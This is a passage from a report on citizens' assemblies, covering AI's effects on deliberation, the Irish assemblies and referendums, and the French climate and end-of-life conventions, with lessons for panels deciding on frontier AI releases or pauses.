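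The gap between the average Republican and the average Democrat narrowed in the deliberative polls by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but it was practically unchanged after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than a human opponent would, but they did not test this. If they are right, an assembly member who relied on a chatbot would miss one of the main benefits of talking with someone who disagrees.

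The models in that experiment had instructions to act as discussion partners. Models can be much more influential when instructed to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The researchers did not test the different task of swaying a panel that hears both sides over several days.

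AI-assisted persuasion is a serious problem for a panel on AI, because the usual protection against a persuasive expert is another expert who disagrees. If a company prepares its testimony with the best available system and its critics can't afford to, the critics are at a disadvantage even with equal time. The company might also be using the model under review. When opinion is close, a small effect can change the result. For example, if a panel of 99 would have voted 52 to 47 against release, persuading three people to switch would reverse the decision.

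### AI as facilitator and note-taker

AI can also affect a panel without arguing for anything. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish uses that strengthen members' abilities from uses that replace them. They argue that an AI system that turns a dense briefing into a podcast helps members reason, while one that weighs competing views for them replaces their reasoning. They are also wary of AI moderators that decide who speaks and enforce rigid time limits, a setup close to the one Tang describes at Taiwan's discussion tables.

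Some of the uses they approve of, such as software that filters and ranks members' questions for the experts, could still steer a panel. Whoever sets up the filter can push an awkward question to the bottom of the list, and the panel might not notice.

Summaries carry a similar risk. Practitioners quoted by Chwalisz and colleagues compare an AI summary of a discussion to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and what they said. The Belgian organisers had GPT-4 summarise transcripts of the discussions and compared the summaries with the facilitators' notes. The two largely agreed, though details were missing in a few cases. Recordings from a laptop in the middle of the table were often too poor to transcribe, but individual microphones worked well. This may explain why Petit and Oleart call the transcription test unsuccessful while the organisers were pleased with it. Neither account includes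 an error rate, which a binding panel would need.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a virtual citizens' assembly from 2023, in which a sample matched to the British population met for three weekly one-hour sessions. Groups of four or five people gave their views on a divisive question, an AI system drafted statements of their common ground, and the members criticised the top-ranked draft. Each round took about 15 minutes, and participants heard no expert testimony. The experiment therefore tested whether AI can help people agree on wording, not whether they can judge evidence. For a decision on release, finding common ground may even be a drawback if it hides a strong minority objection.

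The British think tank Demos brought together 41 randomly selected residents of Camden, in London, for three online sessions on social care, held partly by audio alone. According to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, the residents responded very well to the sessions, but several would have preferred to see one another throughout.

### Safeguards

Organizers usually guard against a biased briefing by having opponents check it. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2025 survey of 1,202 American adults for which experts from each side of the debate reviewed the briefings and the arguments for and against each proposal. This catches errors and missing arguments, but somebody still has to decide what the sides are. On frontier AI, they include at least companies that want to release models, people who want a halt,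 and people who think both groups neglect present harms such as lost jobs. Hewitt and colleagues accept that even Stanford's procedure can't be free of bias, since experts have to select the material.

Organisers could measure bias in the briefings instead of assuming that reviewers have removed it. They could divide a panel of 500 at random, give one half a briefing by the company's experts and the other half a briefing by its critics, and compare the votes before the halves meet. With 250 members in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points, and more if members influence one another. A gap of 25 points would mean that the outcome depended on the briefing, and the convenor should not treat the result as an authorization. None of the panels described here ran such a test.

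The ballot should always include refusal, along with release, release on stated conditions and a delay for a fixed time. The convenor should publish the question before choosing the experts, and let members call witnesses whom the organisers did not pick. The Belgian organisers let members choose the themes but kept control of the speakers, and that control caused the problems. Speakers should declare who pays them. At the virtual worlds panel, Petit and Oleart saw the organisers play a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without explaining its bias.

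Organizers can easily keep AI out of the room, but a rule against consulting a chatbot at home would be nearly impossible to enforce. EPFL's members deliberated without AI and mentioned this with some pride in their preamble. They had 13 days between their two weekends, though, and 87% of the people surveyed beforehand had used an AI tool. The Belgian members had four weeks between sessions. It may be better to offer members a tool that records their questions and its answers, so that both sides could inspect them afterwards. The tool should not come from the company whose model is under review. Nobody has shown that this approach would work, and members might resent having their questions recorded.

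Independent observers are probably the safeguard with the best record. The public knows about the change of speakers in Belgium because two researchers attended throughout and took notes. The members' ratings and the organisers' report give little sign of it. A law that made a panel's vote binding could require the convenor to admit observers chosen by the company, its critics and a university with no stake in the result. It could also require the organisers to publish every change to the speakers or the briefing, with the reason, before the members vote.

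## Ireland: assemblies followed by a national vote

Irish governments have put abortion, same-sex marriage, climate policy and many other issues to randomly selected panels with no legal power. Even so, the Irish process is one of the most widely cited examples of deliberation influencing public decisions, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). Anyone who wants a panel to authorize the release of an AI model will probably cite it too, so it matters who authorized the decisions in Ireland.

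### From a resolution to a vote

Only voters can change the Irish constitution. A proposal that starts with a panel goes through these steps:

1. Both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, pass a resolution that sets up the panel and lists its topics.
2. The members hear evidence, vote on recommendations and report to parliament.
3. A committee of both houses may study the report, as happened with abortion and gender equality.
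4. The government announces which recommendations it accepts and drafts a bill with the exact wording.
5. Both houses pass the bill.
6. Voters approve or reject it by simple majority. If they reject it, the constitution stays as it was.

The panel controls only the second step. The government can drop or rewrite a recommendation at the fourth step, and voters see only the text that the fifth produces. If a recommendation needs an ordinary law instead of a constitutional change, there is no sixth step and parliament decides.

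### The Convention and the marriage referendum

Parliament set up the Convention on the Constitution in July 2012 to consider eight topics, and the Convention's members later chose two more. It had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Convention on the Constitution*. A polling company selected the citizens at random from the electoral register and balanced them by sex, age, region, social class and occupation. The parties nominated the politicians.

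The members spent one weekend in April 2013 on same-sex marriage. They heard from lawyers, gay rights groups and the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference, discussed the evidence in small groups and voted on the Sunday. The Convention on the Constitution (2013) reported that 79% were in favour and 19% against, and that 78% wanted the amendment to oblige the state to provide for same-sex marriage rather than only allow it to. These figures include the politicians' votes, so they don't show how the citizens alone voted. Assuming everybody voted, at least 46 of the 66 citizens (70%) must have been in favour, even if all 33 politicians were.

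The government had promised to respond to each report within four months. It took about six months to respond to the report on same-sex marriage. Voters approved the amendment in May 2015 with 62.1% in favour, two years after the Convention's ballot.

On the same day, voters rejected another of the Convention's recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, with 73% against. The Convention had only narrowly backed it, by 50% to 47%. Because the Convention pooled the ballots of citizens and politicians, nobody can tell whether most of the citizens supported the change.

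The Convention also settled its ballot wording quickly. According to an information note that the Citizens' Assembly gave its members in March 2017, the Convention's legal and academic team drafted each ballot paper on the Saturday night. The Convention's members discussed it on Sunday morning, and the chair judged whether they agreed on the wording by listening for "yes" or "no" from the floor. According to the note, time was short, which limited the chair's ability to take up suggestions. That is a weak procedure for a question about a frontier model, where the difference between "release" and "release to vetted customers" could decide the result.

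### Recommendations that never reached voters

The Convention made 38 recommendations, 18 of which needed a constitutional change. The government accepted six of the 18. Voters have decided three of those six, two in 2015 and one in October 2018, when 65% approved removing the offence of blasphemy. The government also accepted a voting age of 16 but did not hold a referendum on it. In the Convention, 52% of members wanted to lower the voting age. When members were asked to choose a new age, 48% preferred 16 and 39% preferred 17.

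Members' support was a poor guide to which proposals went forward. Lowering the minimum age for presidents had 50% support and went to a referendum. Stronger constitutional protection for economic, social and cultural rights had 85% support, and 59% of members chose the strongest option, a duty that courts could enforce. The government responded to the report on these rights on 14 January 2016, nearly two years after the Convention's last meeting, and did not accept the recommendation. In 2026 the journalist Justine McCarthy was still calling for a vote on it in The Irish Times' *One big idea*. Giving citizens abroad the right to vote for president had 78% support. The government committed to a referendum on this in 2017, but it was not on the ballot in the referendums of 2018, 2019 or 2024.

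Reforms that politicians could carry out without a referendum did better. The government accepted an electoral commission and a secret ballot for the speaker of the Dáil, the lower house.

A final referendum therefore lets voters reject a panel's mistakes, but it doesn't stop a government from ignoring the panel, because voters can't call a vote on proposals the government has shelved. About 78% of the Convention's members wanted citizens to be able to petition for a referendum, but the government did not accept that either.

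### The abortion referendum

The Citizens' Assembly that met from 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens, no politicians, and a judge, Mary Laffoy, as chair. It spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment, which voters had approved in 1983. The amendment added Article 40.3.3 to the constitution, which gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's and ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances.

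In April 2017, 91 members voted by secret ballot. The Journal reports that 87% were against keeping the clause in full. They then chose to replace or amend it rather than repeal it, by a margin of 12 points according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time*. In a further vote, 57% wanted new text explicitly letting parliament legislate on abortion. Members also recommended allowing abortion without restriction up to the twelfth week. IBTimes UK's *Citizen's Assembly votes overwhelmingly to liberalise Ireland's abortion laws* reports 72% support for abortion on socio-economic grounds and 80% where the foetus had an abnormality unlikely to cause death.

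Politicians then changed the proposal twice. The parliamentary committee preferred outright repeal, by 14 votes to 6, and backed the twelve-week rule by 12 to 5 with four abstentions, according to *Committee recommends repealing the Eighth* (2017). It did not adopt the two wider grounds. The government's amendment was closer to the assembly's version than to the committee's because it replaced the clause with a sentence allowing parliament to regulate abortion by law. Ministers published an outline of the law they would pass if the amendment succeeded, so voters knew roughly what a Yes vote would lead to. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted Yes. The resulting law allowed abortion on request up to twelve weeks and afterwards only on narrow grounds.

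It is harder to say how much the assembly contributed. Slugger O'Toole's *Sinn Féin Propose Setting Up A Citizens Assembly on Irish Unity* (2026) quotes an article for the Electoral Reform Society that credits 99 ordinary citizens with helping to break years of political deadlock. But Newstalk reported at the time that the assembly's vote was broadly in line with recent opinion polls. If so, the assembly probably did more to make politicians willing to put the question to voters than to change voters' views. That still mattered, because politicians of all parties had avoided the subject for years.

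### Climate: recommendations without a referendum

The same assembly spent two weekends in 2017 on how the state could make Ireland a leader on climate change. Its members supported measures that politicians tend to avoid. About 80% said they would pay higher taxes on carbon-intensive activities, and 89% wanted a tax on greenhouse gas emissions from farming.

Parliament set up a special committee to consider the report, and the government published a national climate plan in June 2019. A 2021 law committed the country to climate neutrality by 2050, with carbon budgets before then, and parliament also legislated for yearly rises in the carbon tax. Neither the plan nor the law included the tax on farm emissions. The other reports from 2016–18, on an ageing population, referendums and fixed-term parliaments, had much less effect.

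Most decisions about AI would not need a constitutional change, so the climate case is their closest Irish equivalent. Parliament authorized the climate measures, and it could adopt the assembly's proposed carbon tax and leave out its proposed farm tax without a referendum. Nobody can say how much of the climate law parliament would have passed without the assembly, because the European Union was setting targets and Green candidates did well in the 2019 elections.

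### Family and care in 2024

Parliament set up the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality in July 2019. It made 45 recommendations, three of them for constitutional change. According to the Oireachtas' *Gender Equality Committee recommends referendum on woman in the home section* (2022), the assembly's members wanted an explicit reference to gender equality in the constitution's guarantee of equality and a more inclusive definition of the family, which the constitution bases on marriage. They also wanted to replace Article 41.2, which recognises a woman's "life within the home", with gender-neutral text obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community.

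A parliamentary committee drafted precise wording for all three and asked for a referendum in 2023. A week before the eventual vote, a committee member told the Dáil that the request had been unanimous and that the delay had disappointed them (Oireachtas, 2024).

The government put two amendments to the voters and left out the one on gender equality. The family amendment extended the definition of family to "other durable relationships", a phrase whose meaning remained unclear during the campaign. Under the care amendment, the state would "strive to support" care within families. This duty was weaker than the one the assembly had asked for and left out care in the wider community.

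The Convention had voted on the same clause in 2013, on a scale of obligation from 1 ("endeavour to support") to 5 ("shall support"). Only 20% of members chose 1, and 77% chose 3 or higher. The wording that voters saw in 2024 was close to 1, so it was weaker than most members of the first panel had wanted and weaker than the second panel wanted.

On 8 March 2024, 67% of voters rejected the family amendment and 74% rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of just over 44%, according to eolas Magazine's *No-no*. The care amendment lost by a record margin. Gallagher (2024) writes in *Post referendum reflections* that the scale of the defeat surprised everyone.

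### Why the voters said no

The idea that Irish voters were more conservative than the assemblies explains little of the referendums' failure. According to CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage*, opinion polls suggested that about 20% of voters would have rejected the amendments whatever the wording, and many No voters must have voted Yes to same-sex marriage and to abortion. Vote totals at least partly support the second claim. Roughly 0.72 million people voted No in the 2018 abortion referendum, and about 1.1 million voted No on care. Even if every No voter from 2018 voted No again, nearly 400,000 people who rejected the care amendment had either voted Yes to abortion or not voted in 2018.

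Supporters of assemblies prefer to blame the government's rewording, because that clears the panel, and some evidence supports them. Some voters clearly thought the care amendment was empty. The Irish Times' *No voters have their say* (2024) takes its headline from a reader who had come to see it as "just fluff", although people who write in to a newspaper are not a representative sample of voters. The rewording had also removed more of the panel's substance from the care amendment than from the other amendment, and the care amendment did seven points worse.

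But the family amendment lost by two to one as well. Gallagher found a correlation of 0.96 between the Yes percentages in the two votes, so places that disliked one disliked the other almost as much. Many people may have been judging the two as a package, or judging the government, and the exact wording of either may have made little difference to them. (The figures compare places, so they can't show directly how individuals voted.)

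The earlier referendums also count against a simple version of the rewording story.

| Referendum | What members voted | Change before the vote | Popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% in favour | None of substance | 62% for |
| Lower age for presidential candidates, 2015 | 50% in favour, 47% against | Government chose the age, 21 | 73% against |
| Abortion, 2018 | 87% against keeping the clause in full | Committee dropped some grounds, government redrafted | 66% for |
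| Blasphemy, 2018 | 61% against keeping the offence | Government dropped the replacement that 53% of members wanted | 65% for |
| Family, 2024 | Recommended a more inclusive definition | Government wrote its own text | 67% against |
| Care, 2024 | Recommended a duty to support care | Government weakened the duty | 74% against |

Voters passed the abortion and blasphemy proposals after politicians altered them, but rejected the presidential age proposal, which politicians had left largely alone. Six referendums are too few to establish a pattern, but changing the text is clearly neither necessary nor sufficient for defeat. The direction of the change may matter. In 2018 politicians made the proposals narrower or simpler, so Yes voters still got most of what they wanted. In 2024 the strongest campaigners for change lost the part they cared about, and cautious voters gained nothing in exchange.

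That fits Gallagher's account of the campaign. He writes that many advocates of a Yes vote "virtually held their noses" and called the wording better than nothing, while all the conviction was on the No side. The rewording may have hurt the Yes side more by discouraging its campaigners than by putting off voters who had compared the texts.

The timetable made things worse. Both houses passed the bills on 24 January, 44 days before polling day, according to the *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) by An Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission, which the Convention had asked for. The commission began its information campaign the day after the bills passed. It has since recommended that governments publish the wording of an amendment at least 16 weeks before the vote. Ireland Votes, an advocacy group, also supports a 16-week minimum.

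The weak case for a Yes vote probably did more harm than conservative opinion, and the case was weak in large part because the assembly's text had been reworded. It is unclear whether the original text would have passed.

### Whether voters trusted the assemblies

There is little evidence that voters approved the marriage and abortion amendments because a panel had recommended them, which would mean the panels came close to deciding the matter. In *'Systematizing' Constitutional Deliberation* (2019), David Farrell, Jane Suiter and Clodagh Harris draw on an exit poll from the abortion referendum in which most voters had heard of the assembly. But voters can know that an assembly met without being influenced by its view. People who follow the news are also more likely to have heard of an assembly, and they may differ from other voters in ways that affect their vote. Separating the panel's influence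 from these differences would require an experiment that told some voters about the panel and not others.

Farrell led the Convention's academic and legal team, and Suiter and Harris were on it. They know the process better than almost anyone, but they also have a stake in how it is judged.

The referendum results are stronger evidence that the public did not simply defer to panels. If it had, it would have lowered the age for presidential candidates in 2015 and might well have passed at least one amendment in 2024. Irish voters evidently treated an assembly's recommendation as one consideration, if they considered it at all. This eases Lafont's worry about blind deference, but it also suggests that a panel's approval might not be enough to make the public accept a risky AI model.

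### What carries over to AI

In the constitutional cases, the assembly prepared the question and the people authorized the change in a national vote. Opponents of same-sex marriage had to accept it because they had been given a vote and lost, not because 79% of an assembly of a hundred people had supported it.

A country could use the same sequence for a standing rule about frontier AI, such as a ban on some class of systems and the conditions for lifting it. A panel would work out the conditions, parliament would turn them into a bill, and voters would accept or reject it by majority. This would give a definite meaning to the "strong public buy-in" that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. The process is far too slow for decisions about releasing individual systems. The abortion amendment took 13 months from the assembly's ballot to the referendum, and the vote on care came four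 years and eight months after parliament set up the panel.

When a referendum follows, a simple majority of the panel is probably enough to put a question to voters, since they can still reject it. In Ireland, the 75% threshold that suits a panel with the final say would have kept both the blasphemy proposal and the assembly's preferred replacement for the abortion clause off the ballot, though about two thirds of voters approved each change.

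Ireland has not tried one fairly simple remedy for the rewording problem. After the government drafts its text, the assembly's members could meet for one more day and vote on whether it still reflects what they recommended. The government could go ahead regardless, but voters would know the result. With AI, the temptation to reword would be stronger, because changing a few words turns "no release until outside testers approve" into "no release until the developer has consulted outside testers."

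It is harder to get a government to consult an assembly in the first place. In July 2026 the Dáil defeated a Sinn Féin bill that would have set up an assembly on Irish unity, after the government opposed it. IrishCentral's *Irish unity* reports that the prime minister, Micheál Martin, has since announced plans for a government body on the country's constitutional future that will draw on academics and other experts.

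A proposed citizens' assembly on AI is also still waiting to be convened. A parliamentary committee on AI called for one in its first interim report in December 2025, according to RTÉ. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated the call in June 2026, when its vice chair, James Geoghegan, pressed the government to act. Geoghegan belongs to Fine Gael, which is in government. In mid-August the Citizens’ Assembly website still stated that no assembly was in operation. The assembly he proposes would consider how the country should deal with the changes AI will bring to jobs, schools and health care, a very different task from ruling on a particular model. A statute that required the government to convene a panel whenever a fixed condition was met, and to hold a parliamentary vote on any recommendation with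 enough support, would at least stop ministers from avoiding the question by doing nothing.

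## France: a promise to act on an assembly's proposals

Irish governments promised their assemblies a reply. In April 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, went further, promising the members of a planned Citizens' Convention for Climate that their proposals would go "sans filtre" (without filter) to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or straight into government regulations. No law obliged him to keep this promise. The treatment of the convention's 149 proposals is probably the best available evidence of how reliable such promises are.

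### What Macron promised

The promise came out of the Gilets Jaunes (Yellow Vests) crisis. From November 2018, protesters occupied roundabouts across France over a planned rise in the carbon tax, lower speed limits on rural roads and tax cuts that favoured the rich. In a letter of July 2019, the prime minister asked 150 people chosen by lottery for measures that would cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The members met for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020, and the assembly cost €6.7 million in total.

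These figures come from *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed study by some thirty academics, including Landemore. Most of them observed the convention.

In return for the promise, Macron wanted texts that the state could use as they stood, so the organisers gave the members six legal experts to turn their ideas into legislation. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) contrasts this with Britain's climate assembly, which had about a tenth of the budget and was meant to inform a political chamber, while the French one was cast as a political chamber itself. Terra Nova's *Convention citoyenne pour le climat* (2020), a report by one of the convention's two chairs and his adviser, describes the promise as covering the most finished proposals. The phrase "without filter" doesn't imply that condition, and somebody has to decide which proposals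 are finished enough.

Macron also had different amounts of control over the three routes. His government could issue a regulation by itself. It could also put a bill before parliament, which could amend or reject it. He could call a referendum on some ordinary laws, but a referendum on the constitution first needed the agreement of both chambers. "Without filter" could therefore mean, at most, that Macron would not filter the proposals himself. At the members' first session, the prime minister told them that the government and parliament remained as filters under the constitution, and including the government already took back part of the promise.

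### Who shaped the proposals

The organisers generated 300,000 phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and filled quotas for age, sex, education, region, type of area and occupation. They set no quota for attitudes to climate change, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the public was.

A governance committee co-chaired by two think-tank representatives ran the convention. It divided the agenda into housing, work, transport, food and consumption. All five concern energy use, so members hardly discussed energy production, including nuclear power. The committee picked most of the speakers and did not act on several requests from members for particular experts. Speakers who disagreed took turns but had no chance to challenge each other's evidence. Giraudet and colleagues also saw one of the chairs speak as an expert and advisers push some measures and discourage others.

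They conclude, with good examples, that the members nevertheless kept their freedom of choice. Several people on the steering bodies wanted referendums on the practical measures, but the members refused by large majorities. Members also proposed a lower motorway speed limit, which most experts had not suggested.

The carbon tax is a more awkward example. In a survey at the first session, 72 of 136 members supported raising it. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion with economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never returned to the subject. By the end, 57% of those voting wanted a five-year wait before anyone even discussed an increase. The members had certainly stood up to the organisers, but a handful of them had also closed a question on which the room was divided. (One of them cited the researchers' own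 questionnaire as proof of a hidden agenda, and the researchers admit that some of its questions could have seemed biased.)

In June 2020 the members voted on 44 blocks of up to 13 measures each. They rejected only one, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours. Of the blocks they approved, a motorway limit of 110 km/h got 60% and the rest got at least 85%. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting by block raised these figures, because members could reject a measure only by rejecting its whole block. The full report won 95% of the votes cast, according to the Convention citoyenne pour le climat (2020). Members had received rough estimates of each measure's effect on emissions only days before the vote, and nobody had worked out whether the measures together would reach the 40% target.

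### From 149 proposals to one law

A week later Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals and used what he called "jokers" to reject three: a 4% tax on company dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers then reworked many of the rest into a single bill. Giraudet and colleagues count the jokers and the reworking as separate breaches of the promise. Meanwhile, business lobbies attacked the proposals on a large scale, according to *Who's after the French “Citizens' Climate Convention”?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), a report critical of the companies involved.

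The government submitted the bill in February 2021. Its own impact study estimated that the measures would achieve between half and two thirds of the target, and the High Council on Climate, an official advisory body, suggested that even this estimate was too high. After more than 7,000 proposed amendments in the National Assembly, both chambers agreed on the Climate and Resilience Law in July 2021.

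The constitutional amendment failed. It would have stated in Article 1 that France "guarantees" the preservation of the environment and biodiversity and fights climate change. The Senate would not accept the convention's wording, so Macron could not hold the referendum.

The members came back in February 2021 to rate the government's response, in a kind of follow-up meeting that Ireland has never held. They gave the government's follow-up an average of 3.3 out of 10, and 2.5 for how far it would achieve the 40% cut fairly. They still gave 7.6 to the ability of citizens' assemblies to improve democratic life. About 20 members gave the follow-up zero, as they did many of the single measures, however fully the government had adopted them. Leaving out those 20 ballots raises the average only to about 4.2, so protest votes don't explain the low rating.

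The marks had little visible effect. The government had submitted its bill about two weeks before the members met, and a source at the ecology ministry told Natura Sciences that the result was not surprising. In May 2021 the deputy Paula Forteza asked the minister a citizen's question about the broken promise. The Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021) lists the question as withdrawn in June 2022 because the parliamentary term had ended.

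### Why counts of adopted proposals differ

Bourdeaud and Ollivier, writing as activists for democratic renewal, count 15 implemented proposals, about a tenth of the total, in *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies?*. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that the state had implemented 20% of the proposals (about 30) and a further 51% in modified form, for a total of about 106.

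Most of the gap between the counts comes from how they treat modified proposals. The members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the government set the limit at two and a half. The train from Paris to Marseille takes a little over three hours, so the members' rule would have closed that air route, while the government's rule leaves it open. The flight ban scores zero in a count of proposals adopted as written and one in a count of proposals adopted in some form. DemocracyNext's *France Bans 2.5 Hour Domestic Flights, Following Climate Convention's Recommendation* presents it as a success for the convention. A fractional score could be 0.63, the ratio of the two time limits, but a score based on the number of passengers affected would be different.

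Other proposals raise the same difficulty:

| Subject | What members asked for | What the government did | As written | In some form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic flights | Ban where the train takes under 4 hours | Ban where it takes under 2.5 hours | No | Yes |
| Ecocide (severe environmental destruction) | A crime | A lesser offence | No | Yes |
| Allowance for cycling or sharing a car to work | Extend it to employees generally | Raised the maximum from €400 to €500 | No | Arguably |
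| Advertising for polluting products | Ban above a set level of harm | Bill proposed criteria for informing consumers | No | Arguably |

Honest readings of the allowance can differ widely. Parliament raised it, but Réseau Action Climat, a network of environmental groups, objected that fewer than 1% of employees received it and that the members' priority had been to extend it. The advertising comparison comes from the Convention citoyenne pour le climat's own table (2021).

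The number of proposals adopted also depends on whether the count is based on ministers' speeches, bills, laws or the decrees that bring laws into force. In 2022 many of the decrees for the climate law were still missing. A count gives the same weight to compelling owners to renovate their buildings as to gathering local transport information in one place. Bourdeaud and Ollivier say the members saw their measures as a single package. On that view, the government's own estimate of half to two thirds of the target is a better measure than any count.

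Even a high count doesn't show that the convention caused the changes, since ministers may have picked proposals they already favoured. Averchenkova and colleagues found some evidence of this in the government's preference for incentives over regulation. But they also found that several proposals had not been part of the political debate before the convention, and that more detailed proposals did better.

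The 71% figure is a reasonable measure of whether the convention influenced policy but a poor measure of whether Macron kept his promise, because a proposal that ministers weakened still counts as influence even though weakening it broke the promise. Changes that parliament made are a different matter, since he could never guarantee that parliament would leave the proposals intact.

### The convention on the end of life

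The prime minister asked the second national convention, held from December 2022 to April 2023, whether the country's arrangements for the end of life suited the different situations people face or needed to change. The organisers had decided after the climate convention that members should answer a question instead of drafting laws. About three quarters of those voting favoured allowing some form of assisted dying. The final report was later approved by 92%, according to DemocracyNext's *End of Life Citizens' Assembly Concludes with 92% Consensus*. Support for the report was higher because it also set out the arguments against assisted dying, so opponents could endorse it.

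Macron's government introduced a bill in 2024, which lapsed when he dissolved the National Assembly that June. The deputy Olivier Falorni brought in a new one in March 2025. The Assembly passed it four times, by a shrinking margin:

| National Assembly vote | For | Against | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 305 | 199 | 106 |
| 25 February 2026 | 299 | 226 | 73 |
| 30 June 2026 | 295 | 232 | 63 |
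| 15 July 2026 | 291 | 241 | 50 |

The first two results are in Tahiti Infos' *Fin de vie* (2026), the third in Vidal's *L'Assemblée nationale adopte en nouvelle lecture la proposition de loi* (2026). The Senate rejected the bill three times and a joint committee failed to find a compromise, according to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026), which also reports the final vote. The National Assembly can overrule the Senate on an ordinary law but not on a constitutional amendment. Regardless of what Macron had promised, the Senate's refusal in 2021 therefore ended the climate amendment, while its three refusals of the assisted dying bill only delayed it.

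On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Council upheld the law with three reservations, two about the right of care providers to refuse to take part and one about patients under legal guardianship (La Gazette France's *Aide à mourir*). Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, whose government included many opponents of the law, made one of the five requests for a ruling. Macron signed the law within days, but doctors can't apply it until the government issues decrees (Boursorama's *La loi sur l'aide à mourir promulguée par le président Macron*, 2026). The target is early 2027 (24matins' *Aide à mourir*, 2026).

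More than three years after the members reported, France has an assisted dying law that agrees with their main answer. Deputies settled the details. They first voted narrowly to let patients choose the method, but later required them to take the drug themselves unless physically unable to. They also decided that psychological suffering alone was not a sufficient reason. It is hard to say how much the convention contributed, because assisted dying had long been popular in French opinion polls and Macron had committed to the reform for his second term. But the result was much easier to judge than the earlier 149 proposals, because the convention had been asked a single question. Organisers of the third convention, held in 2025 on how to structure children's time, again told members that they would not be writing the law.

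### What the promise did, and why parliament could refuse

If a panel gets its authority from an elected body that holds the power in question, the climate convention had very little. Macron was elected, but a French president doesn't make the laws, and parliament had not agreed to delegate its power. But the members had given up nine months of weekends partly because of his promise, so he owed them either unaltered bills or a clear statement beforehand of what he would not accept.

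Parliament was not obliged to pass the assembly's proposals unchanged. Deputies were doing the job voters had given them when they amended the bill, but this could look like a betrayal to anyone who had heard the promise of "without filter". *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) presents the convention as a warning about a state making a promise it cannot keep.

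The promise led members to expect that their text would become law, so they worked with lawyers and produced a 460-page report. That detail probably helped some proposals survive.

The convention did less for public trust. In surveys of about 1,000 people each, at least 65% supported every measure that the convention had considered for a referendum. But in late 2020, 74% of those who had heard of the convention doubted that its members were representative, and many respondents expected the government to adopt only the proposals it liked. Just 28% were confident that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively on complex issues, yet 63% wanted a permanent assembly of 150 such citizens with a veto over laws passed by parliament. Perhaps people want a check on parliament and do not much mind who provides it. These results are weak support for giving a panel a veto over AI models.

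Members of parliament had decent reasons to examine the proposals critically. The volunteers were more environmentalist than the general public, nobody had calculated the proposals' combined effects, and the high votes were partly a result of voting on proposals in blocks. Between 60% and 80% of the assembly's members also voted against a referendum on their practical measures. Some argued that the public would be less "enlightened" than they had become, while others feared that people would use the vote to punish Macron, or dreaded having to campaign. Because they left the decision to elected politicians, it is harder to complain that those politicians used their judgment.

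A parliament has the right to refuse the measures, but it is still responsible for the target, because France had committed itself to the 40% cut. A chamber that removes the flight ban or the speed limit should have to find the missing reductions elsewhere, and do so openly. Ministers could have submitted the members' text unchanged, with their own amendments alongside, and let deputies vote on both. That would have kept the promise literally and taken some parliamentary time. It would also have shown who had weakened which measure, which the public can't easily tell from the finished law.

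### The same promise about a pause in AI development

Suppose a prime minister promises to pass on, without filter, whatever a panel decides about pausing frontier AI. She could probably stop her own departments from buying new models immediately. In most countries, though, she would need a new law to make private companies stop training, so for the main part of a pause she could promise only to submit a bill. She would have kept that promise even if parliament rejected the bill and no training run stopped. The panel's members should know this before they start.

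A company's promise to act on an assembly's proposals is in one way stronger than the French one. Its managers can halt their own training without parliament's approval, just as a French minister can issue a regulation, so they cannot blame parliament if they break their word. But the promise covers only that company's models, and its directors or investors may overrule the managers who made it.

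An unenforceable promise to follow a panel's vote also favours the company. If the panel votes to continue, the company can announce that the public has approved. If the panel votes for a pause, the company can use a "joker" to reject the result, perhaps because a rival is about to release something better. Since the company would have continued either way, the panel's approval did not authorize anything. This is a reason to distrust even a vote to continue unless a statute, a licence or the company's own charter makes a vote to pause binding.

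It would also be hard to agree on which recommendations counted as implemented. A panel might ask a company not to train any model above a certain size for six months. The company might instead pause public releases for a month, continue to train and use its models internally, and report that it had implemented the recommendation in modified form. Or it might accept the six months but raise the size limit enough to exempt every model it was currently training, much as the shorter time limit in France's ban on domestic flights spared the flights to Marseille.

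Giraudet and colleagues call for a clear "commitment structure", meaning that everybody knows in advance how the authorities will respond to a panel's proposals. A commitment to an AI pause would have to name the models covered, the activities that must stop, how long the halt lasts and who checks compliance. It should also list the grounds for refusing a proposal. Macron named the three measures he rejected only after the members had voted on them.

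Thirteen months passed between the French climate convention's report and the law that followed. On that timetable, even if everyone acted in good faith, a company could finish training a model, release it and start on the next before parliament decided whether to pause it. A serious promise would therefore include a halt to the training or release from the day of the panel's vote until parliament decides or a fixed deadline passes.

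## Public input exercises run by AI developers

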